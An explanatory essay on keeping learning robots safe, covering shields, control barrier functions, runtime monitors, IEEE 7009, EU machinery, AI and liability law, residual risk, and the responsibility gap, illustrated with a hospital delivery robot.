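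A limit on the average number of close passes per day still allows some days with many more. If close passes happen independently, a robot that averages one a day will make three or more on about one day in twelve. The robot also uses its whole allowance, because nothing rewards it for staying below the limit, and it makes close passes where they save the most time. A patient who gets up at night will therefore meet a robot that takes every corner tightly. The hospital could set a separate limit for each shift, but only if it anticipated the problem.

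The limit also applies only to the finished policy. Early in training λ is too low, and the program can raise it only after counting some close passes by the robot. Developers therefore have good reason to do this training in simulation, or to add a limit that applies from the start.

### Blocking single actions

A shield is a program that removes dangerous actions from the robot's choices. With a shield, a robot that learns by trial and error can keep exploring, but only among moves that can't end in a collision.

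The shield must check that the robot will still be able to stop in time after its next move. Suppose the robot is driving at one metre per second, chooses a move every half-second, and is 60 centimetres from a bed. If it drives on, it will be ten centimetres from the bed at its next decision. It needs 15 centimetres to brake, so it will hit the bed whatever it chooses then. The robot also travels ten centimetres during its reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so the shield must block the move whenever the bed is within 75 centimetres.

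A program can find all such moves by working backwards. It marks every situation that is a collision, then every situation in which all available moves lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The robot may then make any move that doesn't lead to a marked situation. The number of situations makes this difficult. A corridor 20 metres long and three metres wide contains 6,000 ten-centimetre squares. With eight headings and five speeds, the robot can be in 240,000 states. Adding one person, who could be in any square, makes 1.44 billion combinations, and adding a second makes 8.6 trillion.

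The developer also has to decide which human movements the shield must account for. If the developer assumes people stand still, the shield will allow moves that are dangerous when someone steps back from a bed. If the developer assumes anyone might run in any direction, the shield may keep the robot at its charging dock on a busy afternoon because no other move counts as safe.

Shields can also affect learning. Suppose the policy chooses to drive on, but the shield stops the robot and the training program credits the policy with a safe trip. The policy will never learn to stop by itself. This does no harm while the shield is working, but the robot relies on it constantly, and any gap in the shield's model of the corridor can cause a collision. A developer can deduct a few points for each intervention so that the policy learns to stay away from the shield's limits.

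### Slowing down with distance

Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so a list of permitted moves suits them badly. A control barrier function expresses the limit as a formula instead. The developer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from people, h = x − 0.5, where x is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The robot may do anything that satisfies

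rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the developer sets. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

If the person is standing still, h shrinks at exactly the speed of the robot's approach, so the rule becomes

speed ≤ α × (x − 0.5)

With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and at 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres. At half a metre its permitted speed is zero. Even if it always drives as fast as the rule allows, h decays as e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

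The rule doesn't depend on how the policy works. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second and the rule allows 0.2, the robot drives at 0.2. When speed, steering and several joints interact, a computer can solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues developed this approach in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems* (2017), which the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites.

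The rule slows the robot down. Suppose the robot has to bring a box to a nurse and stop 0.6 metres from her. Starting 1.5 metres away, it would take 0.9 seconds at full speed, but it takes 2.3 seconds under the rule. Raising α to 2 shortens this to 1.3 seconds, because the robot starts to slow down only when it is one metre away. However, it then has to brake at up to two metres per second squared. A freshly mopped floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 allows only 1.96, so the wheels would start to slide. If the nurse needs the robot to come within 0.4 metres, it will never get that close, whatever α is.

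People who move make the rule much harder to satisfy. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, h shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, and with α at 1 the limit becomes

speed ≤ (x − 0.5) − 1.6

The robot then has to stand still when she is 2.1 metres away and reverse when she is closer. At half a metre it would have to reverse at 1.6 metres per second, which is faster than it can drive. No rule can keep a slow robot at least half a metre away from someone determined to walk into it. The developer can promise only that the robot will have stopped by the time she reaches it.

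The robot also has to apply the rule at every new reading. If α is 2 and the robot carries out its actions in groups lasting 0.8 seconds, it may start a group at full speed from one metre away and finish it 20 centimetres from the patient.

### A simple program in charge of a complicated one

A runtime monitor is a separate component that tracks the robot in operation and intervenes when the robot is about to break a stated limit. It often hands control to a simple fallback controller that brings the robot to a safe state. The main software can be as complex as the developers like, because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback controller and the mechanism that switches control to it. All three may be small enough to check thoroughly.

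In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software can produce unsafe movements when the sensors are noisy. A separate safety program reads the laser distance sensor and has one rule, to send a stop signal if an obstacle is within five centimetres. Another small program between the navigation software and the wheels passes on every speed command unchanged until it receives a stop signal, after which it sends a speed of zero.

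The researchers checked the safety program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, and didn't try to verify the navigation software. They showed that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They used another tool to prove that the program in between, or at least a simplified model of it, sends only zero speeds after a stop request.

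In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped it so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep its routes out of unsafe areas, but the program still had to step in several times. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. Benjumea and colleagues don't report how many times the robot stopped or how much longer the missions took, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how reliable it is or how much it reduces the robot's performance.

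The proof also guarantees less than it seems to. The model checker can't handle exact times, so "eventually" has no deadline, and a robot that stopped after an hour would satisfy the requirement. Registering a stop means only that the program has sent the command, and the wheels can still slide. Five centimetres is also so short that the hospital robot, with its reaction time of 0.1 seconds and its dry-floor brakes, could stop within it only from speeds up to about 0.33 metres per second.

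The override replaces every speed command, apparently including one to reverse, so a robot that stops four centimetres from a wall may stay there until somebody moves it. In a radioactive store, a person would then have to enter the area that the robot was supposed to keep people out of. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping near a hazard may not be safe and that a complete safety argument needs recovery procedures.

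A monitor must also trigger the fallback early enough for it to work. When someone walks towards the hospital robot on a dry floor, the monitor must act by the time they are 1.09 metres apart. A walking robot that needs two seconds to kneel must start at least two seconds before it would fall, so its monitor must predict the fall as well as measure the robot's current state.

### When the alarm is right and the limit is wrong

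The debris-catching project in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues used monitors without a fallback. According to the original study, *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, the monitors ran on log files after each test but could also run live.

Each monitor is a small state machine that reads events one at a time. To verify that the gripper grasps only near the chosen point, the monitor waits for a grasp and then checks the gripper's position. Some verdicts are provisional. A requirement that something must never happen is only "satisfied so far" until the mission ends, but a verdict of violation is final.

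The researchers tested the monitors by deliberately weakening the grip to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the fingers as the arm pulled it in. Two monitors caught the fault about 134 seconds after the robot first detected a grasp, but in the log the loss of the target comes immediately after the wrong force. A live monitor would have had almost no time to act on the warning. Checking the force before the arm began to pull might have helped more, if the grip was already weak by then.

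The monitors also raised alarms when nothing was wrong with the robot. The original requirement was a grip of 180 newtons, which the simulated gripper achieved. The physical gripper could reach 180 newtons at most, and not always, so the researchers changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180, based on experiments. They also reduced the minimum pulling distance by a third, because the arm's safety mode stopped the arm before it reached the original distance. If the monitors had been running live and able to abort, they would probably have stopped good captures.

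Developers should therefore expect to revise limits after testing, and someone has to check that they have good reasons. The team had evidence for its new range, since the gripper held the target at forces below 180 newtons and lost it at 40. But a team under pressure to deliver could easily make the same change without experiments, just to stop the alarms.

### What every limit takes on trust

A shield, a barrier function and a monitor all rely on the robot's measurements. If the delivery robot's sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, the robot will register a patient 0.7 metres away as one metre away. With α at 1, it will approach at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2 and stop 20 centimetres from her. The calculation is correct, but the sensor error has moved the boundary 30 centimetres closer to her.

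Developers can easily allow for a bounded sensor error. If they know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 30 centimetres, they can subtract 30 centimetres from every distance reading and accept a slower robot. They can't do this when the sensor misses a person altogether. A monitor that uses the same sensor as the policy will miss the person too, just as both will receive a reading of a clear path when their shared laser passes through a glass door. In the nuclear inspection robot, both systems shared one laser sensor and one computer. Benjumea and colleagues describe this as a shortcut for a proof of concept and say that a final version should have independent sensors and computers.

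The limits also depend on a model of how the robot moves. The barrier rule with α at 2 is valid only while the tyres grip, and the shield's 75 centimetres would not be enough on a wet floor. Constrained training depends even more on its model, because a simulator in which patients never step backwards will undercount close passes.

Limits are still an improvement, because a developer can check them by measuring how often a sensor misses a person and how long the brakes take. Without them, she would have to predict what a network with millions of parameters will do in every possible corridor. But the limits cover only harms that somebody has defined in terms the robot can measure. For example, none of the limits described here would stop a robot from carrying insulin to the wrong bed.

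### A standard for failing safely

The international standard for this kind of protection is IEEE 7009-2024, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe robot does no harm, or as little as possible, when something in it goes wrong. IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, which should be robust, transparent and accountable. Developers, users and regulators can use it. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a requirement-based framework in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. The standard is free to download.

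*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was still a draft, names the causes of failure that the standard was meant to address, including environmental stresses, worn components and the robot's own inadequate model of its environment. For the delivery robot, a bag of saline leaking into the housing would be a stress, and a thin brake pad would be wear. The glass door is a case of an inadequate model. A circuit can test itself for moisture, and a technician can measure a brake pad, but no part is faulty when the robot has never learned that glass is solid. A fail-safe mechanism therefore has to detect the consequences, for instance with a bumper that cuts the motors on contact.

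The standard was originally meant to include clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, according to the 2017 project request reproduced by StandICT.eu. The scope of the published standard doesn't mention such a scale. It would have helped a hospital choose between two robots, but it would have been hard to define. For example, it would have had to rank a robot that stops reliably after a power cut but badly after a sensor fault against one that does the opposite.

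The working group has since begun a follow-on project, P7009.1, which IEEE approved in November 2024. According to Benjumea and colleagues, it concerns safety management and interventions when a system behaves anomalously, which is the function of a runtime monitor.

### European law on machines that learn

IEEE 7009 is voluntary, but a manufacturer must follow the law of the countries where it sells its robots. In the European Union, the main law for a robot like this will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive that has applied since 2009, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation covers most machines with moving parts and a drive, but not cars or research machines built for temporary use in laboratories.

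Under the EU machinery regulation, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess the six categories in Part A of Annex I. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists these categories. They include vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated nail guns, and safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A related category covers machines with such a system built in. Annex II, which gives examples of safety components, uses the same wording.

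The regulation allows the European Commission to put a category on this list if that category presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Learned safety functions currently seem to meet both of these conditions. If that changes, the Commission can move them to a less strict list, and it must consider known accidents and serious close calls when it decides.

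Compulsory assessment applies only to the safety function. It would cover a learned detector that decides when to brake, but not a learned navigation policy that takes corners tightly, even though that policy makes the robot rely more on its brakes.

The law still covers the policy indirectly, because Annex III sets requirements for the whole machine. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, including hazards it can foresee from how the machine is intended to evolve after sale. A control system that evolves by itself must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions. Under Annex III, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery", or by its operators, where these could lead to hazardous situations.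 This explicitly includes the learning phase.

So the regulation doesn't forbid a robot to learn on the ward. The delivery robot may learn a faster route, but it may not learn to ignore the speed limit near corners or to shorten its stopping distance. This is the principle behind a shield or a barrier function, in legal form. (Another clause says that nothing a machine is holding may fall, which the robot with the three-kilogram box of saline would have broken without learning anything.)

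Annex III also requires that the machine be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and that the data remain available for one year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Both records exist only so that the manufacturer can show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. They are a poor substitute for a near-miss log. If the robot brushes past a patient without triggering its stop function, the safety software may have made no decision to record. A hospital that wants to learn from such events has to ask for a fuller log in its contract.

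### Is a finished model "self-evolving"?

Most developers train a network, fix its parameters and then sell it. The safety function of a robot that uses such a network may need an independent assessment, depending on what "self-evolving" means, but the regulation's 38 definitions don't include that term.

On the narrow reading, a component evolves by itself only if it keeps changing after sale. Much of the text supports this. Annex III refers to hazards that might arise during the machine's life from its "intended evolution", and a fixed network doesn't evolve. Annex II has a separate entry for "software ensuring safety functions", where a fixed network would fit well enough.

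On the broad reading, the words cover any safety component whose behaviour came from machine learning, since that behaviour was learned in training and not written by a programmer. The phrase "fully or partially" gives this reading some support, but the purpose of the list supports it more, because independent assessment is meant for technologies whose risks are hard to judge. The risks of a detector that may not recognise a wheelchair are just as hard to judge on the day of sale whether or not the detector will change later.

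The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, though the broad one seems to fit its purpose better. If the narrow reading is adopted, a manufacturer can avoid compulsory assessment by switching learning off before delivery, and nearly all will do so. That would remove the danger of drift but leave the manufacturer to judge for itself whether its detector recognises wheelchairs. A cautious manufacturer could still ask for an independent assessment, and a hospital could insist on one.

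### What the Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act was meant to work alongside the Machinery Regulation. It adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and it originally applied in full to AI used as a safety component of a machine. In 2026 the EU changed this with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

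The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) requires the Commission to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

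The Council's text justifies the change by the overlap between the two laws and the special nature of machinery. Without it, a manufacturer might have had to show under each law that its learned detector recognises people reliably. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from the IoT M2M Council, a trade body, likewise presents the reform as a way to avoid dual certification. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied hard for the reform, though a wiki is weak evidence for what happened in negotiations. EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents, expects that manufacturers will in principle need no separate assessment under the AI Act.

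The argument is good as far as duplicate paperwork goes. Two assessments of the same detector don't make it twice as safe, and the money might be better spent on testing with more wheelchairs.

Trade unions have also followed the reform, and EUROGIP refers readers to the European Trade Union Confederation's position. People who work next to these machines have at least two reasons to be wary. Their level of protection now depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write, and the list of duties those requirements must reflect covers only manufacturers. It omits the AI Act's duties for employers, such as informing workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. Other labour law may fill that gap, but the Machinery Regulation is unlikely to, because it covers the design and construction of machines.

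Timing is a weaker objection to moving machinery out of Section A. From January 2027 until August 2028, manufacturers will be able to sell robots under the Machinery Regulation without the additions. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied any sooner if machinery had stayed in Section A. The objection that this date is too late therefore applies to the postponement.

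EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the existing safety requirements apply in full even though there are no harmonised standards on AI for machinery yet. Until there are, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. If those don't exist either, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess the risks against current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology.

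### Freeze, approve or keep learning

A manufacturer has to choose how its robots may change after sale. The simplest choice is to freeze the model. The test results then remain valid as long as conditions stay the same, and an engineer who finds a fault in one robot knows that the others have it too. But conditions will change. In a hospital, for example, staff will move the furniture and buy a different type of wheelchair. If a change causes a frozen robot to make a mistake, the robot will keep making it until someone replaces its software.

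The manufacturer can also collect experience from the robots, train a new version elsewhere and approve it before release, but testing time limits how often it can do this. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day needs three days to complete the 300 trips that support a limit of one close pass in 100 trips. For a limit of one in 1,000, it needs a month, so a manufacturer that releases weekly updates would need more than one test robot.

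Frequent updates also increase the chance that a bad one will be approved. A version that makes a close pass on one trip in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trips without any. If a manufacturer submitted such a version every week, two or three would be approved in a year. The manufacturer should therefore test frequent updates more strictly, release each one to a few robots first, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

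European law influences this choice through its definition of "substantial modification". A digital change counts as one only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs certain further protection, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. The definition excludes updates that the manufacturer planned from the start. This sensibly encourages manufacturers to plan for updates, but it also tempts them to describe the plan so broadly that it covers anything.

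Robots that learn in use adapt fastest, but nobody can test the result in the same way. If a policy changes every night, each version makes only 100 trips, too few to complete a test of 300. The records that BS 8611 recommends would show which robot had changed, but not whether it was still safe. The safety of such a robot must depend entirely on limits that learning can't alter. Those limits may be enough under the Machinery Regulation, but not under the stricter table in TR 5469.

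A manufacturer can restrict learning more tightly in some parts of a robot than in others. It could reasonably freeze the stop function and its limits, and change the navigation policy only through approved updates. The robot could keep learning things such as where beds usually stand or which lift is slow in the morning, as long as a mistake would cause nothing worse than a delay. The developers would have to check this, because a robot that expects an empty corridor might enter it faster. A speed limit near corners that applies regardless of the learned map would address that risk.

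## How much error is acceptable, and who answers for it

Even a hospital delivery robot with a stop function that can't be modified and a speed limit at every corner will sometimes hurt somebody. Engineers call the risk that remains after all precautions "residual risk". The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't fully settle how to do so. NIST's AI risk framework leaves the decision to organisations, communities and regulators. A hospital therefore has to choose a threshold, and whether a robot is acceptable can depend on that choice.

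### Fewer injuries, but more to frail patients

BS 8611 gives two thresholds for a robot's risk. It should be no higher than the risk of a person performing the same action, and it should be as low as reasonably practicable. Much of the case for driverless cars rests on another threshold, that the machine should reduce total harm. The UK-RAS Network says research on driverless cars began with the wish to remove human error from the roads.

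Suppose 10,000 people use the hospital's corridors in a year, and 1,000 of them are frail patients. The table shows how many people the porters injure with their trolleys and how many the robots would injure on the same deliveries.

| Who delivers | Frail patients injured | Others injured | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porters | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Robots | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Robots that slow down near frail patients' wards | 3 | 3 | 6 |

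The robots never get tired or distracted, so they rarely hit a healthy adult. But their detectors often recognise a woman bent over a walking frame too late, whereas a porter who sees her slows down instinctively.

The robots cause 40 per cent fewer injuries in total, but this figure counts all injuries equally, and a fall that bruises a visitor may break a patient's hip. If an injury to a frail patient counts as much as w injuries to other people, the porters cause 16 + 4w units of harm and the robots 3 + 9w. The robots cause less harm only if w is below 2.6. By this threshold, a hospital that thinks a broken hip is three times as bad as a bruise should reject the robots, even though they injure fewer people.

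The comparison with a human depends on what "the same action" means. The robots do better than the porters if the action is delivering medicines, with 12 injuries against 20, but worse if it is passing a frail patient in a corridor, with 9 against 4. The result also depends on which porters the robots are compared with. Suppose two of the ten porters are new and cause half the injuries. The other eight would injure 12.5 people a year if they made all the deliveries, so the robots are only slightly safer than experienced porters.

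To apply the remaining threshold, the hospital has to consider what further precautions it could take. British regulators generally expect a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose slowing the robots near wards with frail patients would prevent six injuries a year but add 20 seconds to each of 50,000 deliveries. The delays would add up to about 280 hours of robot time, which costs £2,800 at £10 an hour. The hospital could hardly call that precaution impracticable, so the faster robots don't meet the threshold, however well they compare with porters.

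If the only available precaution were a separate corridor costing several million pounds, the faster robots would probably pass, and the hospital could accept nine injured patients a year even though the porters had injured four. BSI avoids this result by applying both its thresholds, at least if the hospital compares robots and porters patient by patient.

### Who bears the risk

A frail patient is about twice as likely as anyone else to be injured when porters are used, and 27 times as likely with the faster robots. The UK-RAS Network treats such a redistribution of risk as an ethical issue in its own right and suggests applying the principle of distributive justice, which requires the distribution to be rational and defensible.

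The old distribution is not obviously more defensible than the new one. Nobody chose it, and keeping the porters means that 13 more staff and visitors get hurt each year so that five patients don't. But the 13 people who would be spared by replacing the porters can't share that benefit with the patients, whose own risk would more than double. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a residual risk needs to be justified as well as limited, and that the justification depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. In this hospital, the managers would accept the risk and the frail patients would bear it.

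A separate limit for each vulnerable group would prevent the trade, but it would require more data than most hospitals have. If the robots were no worse than the porters for frail patients, with an average of four injuries a year, they would still injure nine or more in about one year in 50. A hospital that checked twenty such groups would have a 35 per cent chance of seeing at least one such jump by luck. It should treat a bad result for one group as a reason to look at the recordings, not as proof that the robots are worse than the porters for that group.

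With the speed limit, every group is safer than it was with porters, so the argument is unnecessary here. Developers should look for remedies like this before anyone weighs one person's injuries against another's.

The answer can also change after the robots arrive, so Van Lier and colleagues add that an assessment of residual risk must remain open to revision. They mention playground equipment that now burns children because summers are hotter, although nobody has altered it. Similarly, if the hospital opened a ward for hip operations and doubled the number of frail patients, its old calculation would no longer apply.

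### Learning among people who did not agree to it

A robot that learns on the ward poses a further risk, because some of its mistakes come from trying things in order to improve. In medicine, a researcher who wants to try something new on patients has to ask them first.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) explains why this rule doesn't transfer easily. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of its operation to assess its risks and benefits, and he regards its introduction as an experiment on society. A hospital can't identify everyone who will walk down a corridor next month. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let a single visitor veto a robot that helped all the others. The hospital also couldn't tell people everything they were agreeing to, because some of the risks are unknown.

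Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions in place of individual consent. He derived them by adapting three codes for experiments on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) to technology. The table applies seven of the conditions to the delivery robot.

| Condition | What the hospital could do |
| --- | --- |
| No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | Use simulation, dummies and a porter's trolley first |
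| Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Start with one robot in a service corridor |
| No lock-in | Keep enough porters to take over if the robots have to go |
| Approval by a democratically legitimised body | Ask a public health authority, not just the manufacturer |
| Freedom to withdraw | Keep robots out of each ward at fixed hours |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Switch off learning near frail patients |
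| Reversible harm, or else compensation | Set money aside before the first trip |

The option to withdraw is the hardest of these conditions to provide. A patient who needs the toilet can't wait for a robot-free hour, and a nurse who objects to the robot might have to change jobs. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to employees. The conditions are prima facie obligations, which hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and van de Poel doesn't want them used as a checklist. This leaves room for judgement, but a hospital could claim to have a stronger reason whenever a condition is inconvenient.

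Van Lier and colleagues build on his idea and propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test what the robot can do and make sure its appearance doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. A group of experts then decides whether it suits a particular setting. The robot learns by trial and error only after that, first in organisations such as museums and hospitals, and later in private homes. An organisation can identify the people affected, agree on rules with them and expand the robot's area step by step. What the robot learns there sets the boundaries for what it may learn in a home.

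The order makes sense, but a hospital is an odd place to begin. It has plenty of supervisors, but many of the people there cannot step aside or go elsewhere. The robot could first learn a good deal about corners and crowds in a warehouse or a museum, before working near people who use walking frames.

### Could caution make later robots less safe?

Keeping learning robots away from the public has drawbacks. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to anticipate and prevent every risk often weakens people's ability to cope with surprises. Van de Poel also describes David Collingridge's dilemma, in which people can still change a new technology but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too well established to change. Small, early trials among real people are a way to avoid this dilemma, because they reveal problems while a manufacturer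 can still fix them.

Suppose a manufacturer lets its robots explore in one hospital for a year, which causes five extra injuries. What the robots learn reduces injuries in each of 50 hospitals from 12 a year to 10. The trial prevents 100 injuries a year, so forbidding it would do far more harm than allowing it.

This calculation is a serious objection to a complete ban. It doesn't justify every trial, because the five people who got hurt may never visit any of the hospitals that benefit. Medical researchers could often make the same calculation, but the Declaration of Helsinki puts the rights and interests of research subjects above the gain in knowledge. Doctors still run trials under that rule, but they have to design them to protect the people taking part.

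The calculation also credits exploration with everything the manufacturer learns, but engineers can learn from a frozen robot's near misses too. If learning from those near misses alone would reduce the injuries to 10.5 per hospital, exploration prevents 25 injuries a year rather than 100. Exploration may still be worthwhile, particularly for situations that nobody can stage, such as a confused patient grabbing the robot's arm. But the manufacturer should have to show how much of the improvement depends on trying things out near people.

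On these grounds, a hospital may reasonably let a robot make mistakes around people who haven't agreed to them if the worst likely result is a late delivery or a blocked doorway. Limits that learning can't alter have to prevent anything worse. If the developers can't provide such limits, the robot should explore somewhere else. The hospital also needs to name somebody to study the mistakes, because otherwise patients would bear the risk of an experiment that nobody learned from.

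### The responsibility gap

Suppose that a robot has kept learning for six months and has started to drive closer to the handrail than anyone intended. It knocks down a woman on crutches, and her family want to know who is responsible. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in such cases the honest answer may be nobody. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for something only if they control it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
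2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over it.
5. Neither of them is therefore responsible for the harm, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

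A candle illustrates the first two steps. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns her house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Matthias contrasts this with an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Neither the parents nor Sony knew that it would gallop.

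Matthias doesn't think statistics help. A manufacturer may know that 97 per cent of its lifts work almost perfectly, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will work without error. He also thinks society can't give up machines that learn, since tasks such as planetary exploration and traffic control are too complicated for fixed programs. If he is right, the responsibility gap will keep growing.

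The step from prediction to control is the weakest in Matthias's argument. Nobody can predict exactly what a learned policy will do, but Sony could have limited the robot dog's top speed without foreseeing that it would gallop. Engineers can also control a robot after release by monitoring and correcting it. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, credits Schiaffonati with distinguishing control based on anticipation from control that people exercise once a machine is in use. Matthias's third step rules out much of the control based on anticipation, but it leaves some control during use.

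The manufacturer and the hospital also control whether the robot goes on the ward. If they knew it would keep learning, with no limit on what it could learn, they chose the risk even though they couldn't foresee the accident. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but replies that there may have been no safe alternative. That may be true of a lift in a 90-storey building, but it isn't true of a delivery robot, because the hospital could freeze the robot's policy or keep its porters.

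Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, suggest that a robot itself bears more of the responsibility for its mistakes when it has worked out its own rules from experience. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks. Many people blamed Tay, while Microsoft accepted a kind of responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. They also report the objection that if robots were held responsible, people could build dangerous ones and avoid the consequences. Blaming the delivery robot also wouldn't help the woman on crutches, since it has no money to compensate her and can't be sorry.

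### Paying without being to blame

Marino and Tamburrini reply that Matthias applies his first step too broadly. Control may be necessary for moral responsibility, but courts have long made people pay for harm they didn't control. Parents can be liable for what their children break, pet owners for bites, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Some of these rules rest on the principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, meaning that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its disadvantages. Since manufacturers profit from robots that learn, they can be held liable on the same principle when a robot learns something harmful.

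On this view, society has to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and how to share the cost of compensation, but doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside the robot. Van Lier and colleagues also compare robots with animals when they suggest insurance schemes for household robots and licences for owners of specialised ones.

The reply works for compensation but doesn't resolve the problem of blame that Matthias raised. Marino and Tamburrini implicitly accept this when they confine the gap to moral responsibility. Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who can be asked to explain her intentions, or whom others may rightly resent. An insurer can pay for the woman's operation, but the payment doesn't show her family whether somebody treated her safety carelessly.

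If an engineer skipped the night-time test with the dummy, or a manager ignored a month of near misses, a victim's family can blame that person in the ordinary way, and the robot's ability to learn doesn't excuse them. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame, as when a Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that society already accepts this for accidents and shares the cost. It is harder to accept when a company has chosen to sell the machine and will sell more.

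Liability without blame can also become an ordinary expense. Suppose the robots save the hospital £500,000 a year, and the 12 injuries cost an average of £30,000 each in compensation. The total is £360,000, which is less than the robots save, so the hospital has no financial reason to stop using them.

Assigning duties before anything goes wrong partly solves this problem. One of van de Poel's conditions is that responsibility for monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment be clearly divided. If a named engineer has to review every change in the robot's route and has the authority to switch it off, the family can ask whether she did her job, even if she didn't predict the new route. But assigning her these duties only decides in advance who gets blamed unless the hospital also gives her enough time and information to carry them out.

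### How European law treats continued learning

Within the EU, the rules on compensation are about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. It will apply to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 will continue to cover older ones. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says "after 9 December", which would have left products from that one day under neither law. A correction in May 2026 moved the start forward by a day.)

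The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives much the same reason as Marino and Tamburrini. It describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. It also states that software is a product and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The woman on crutches could claim for her injury. A patient whom the robot only frightened could claim only if a doctor recognised psychological damage. The hospital couldn't claim for its broken vials, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

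She would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the robot's intended users. A patient who meets the robot in a corridor isn't obviously one of those users, but the list of circumstances isn't exhaustive, so a court could still consider her frailty.

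Manufacturers normally escape liability if they can show that a defect probably arose after sale, which would cover nearly everything a robot learns on the ward. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control or to a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates counts as having control, so it will usually remain liable for a robot that learns to keep close to the handrail in its sixth month of use. If the hospital retrains the robot without the manufacturer's consent, the hospital could count as the manufacturer, provided that the change is substantial and the hospital then puts the robot into service.

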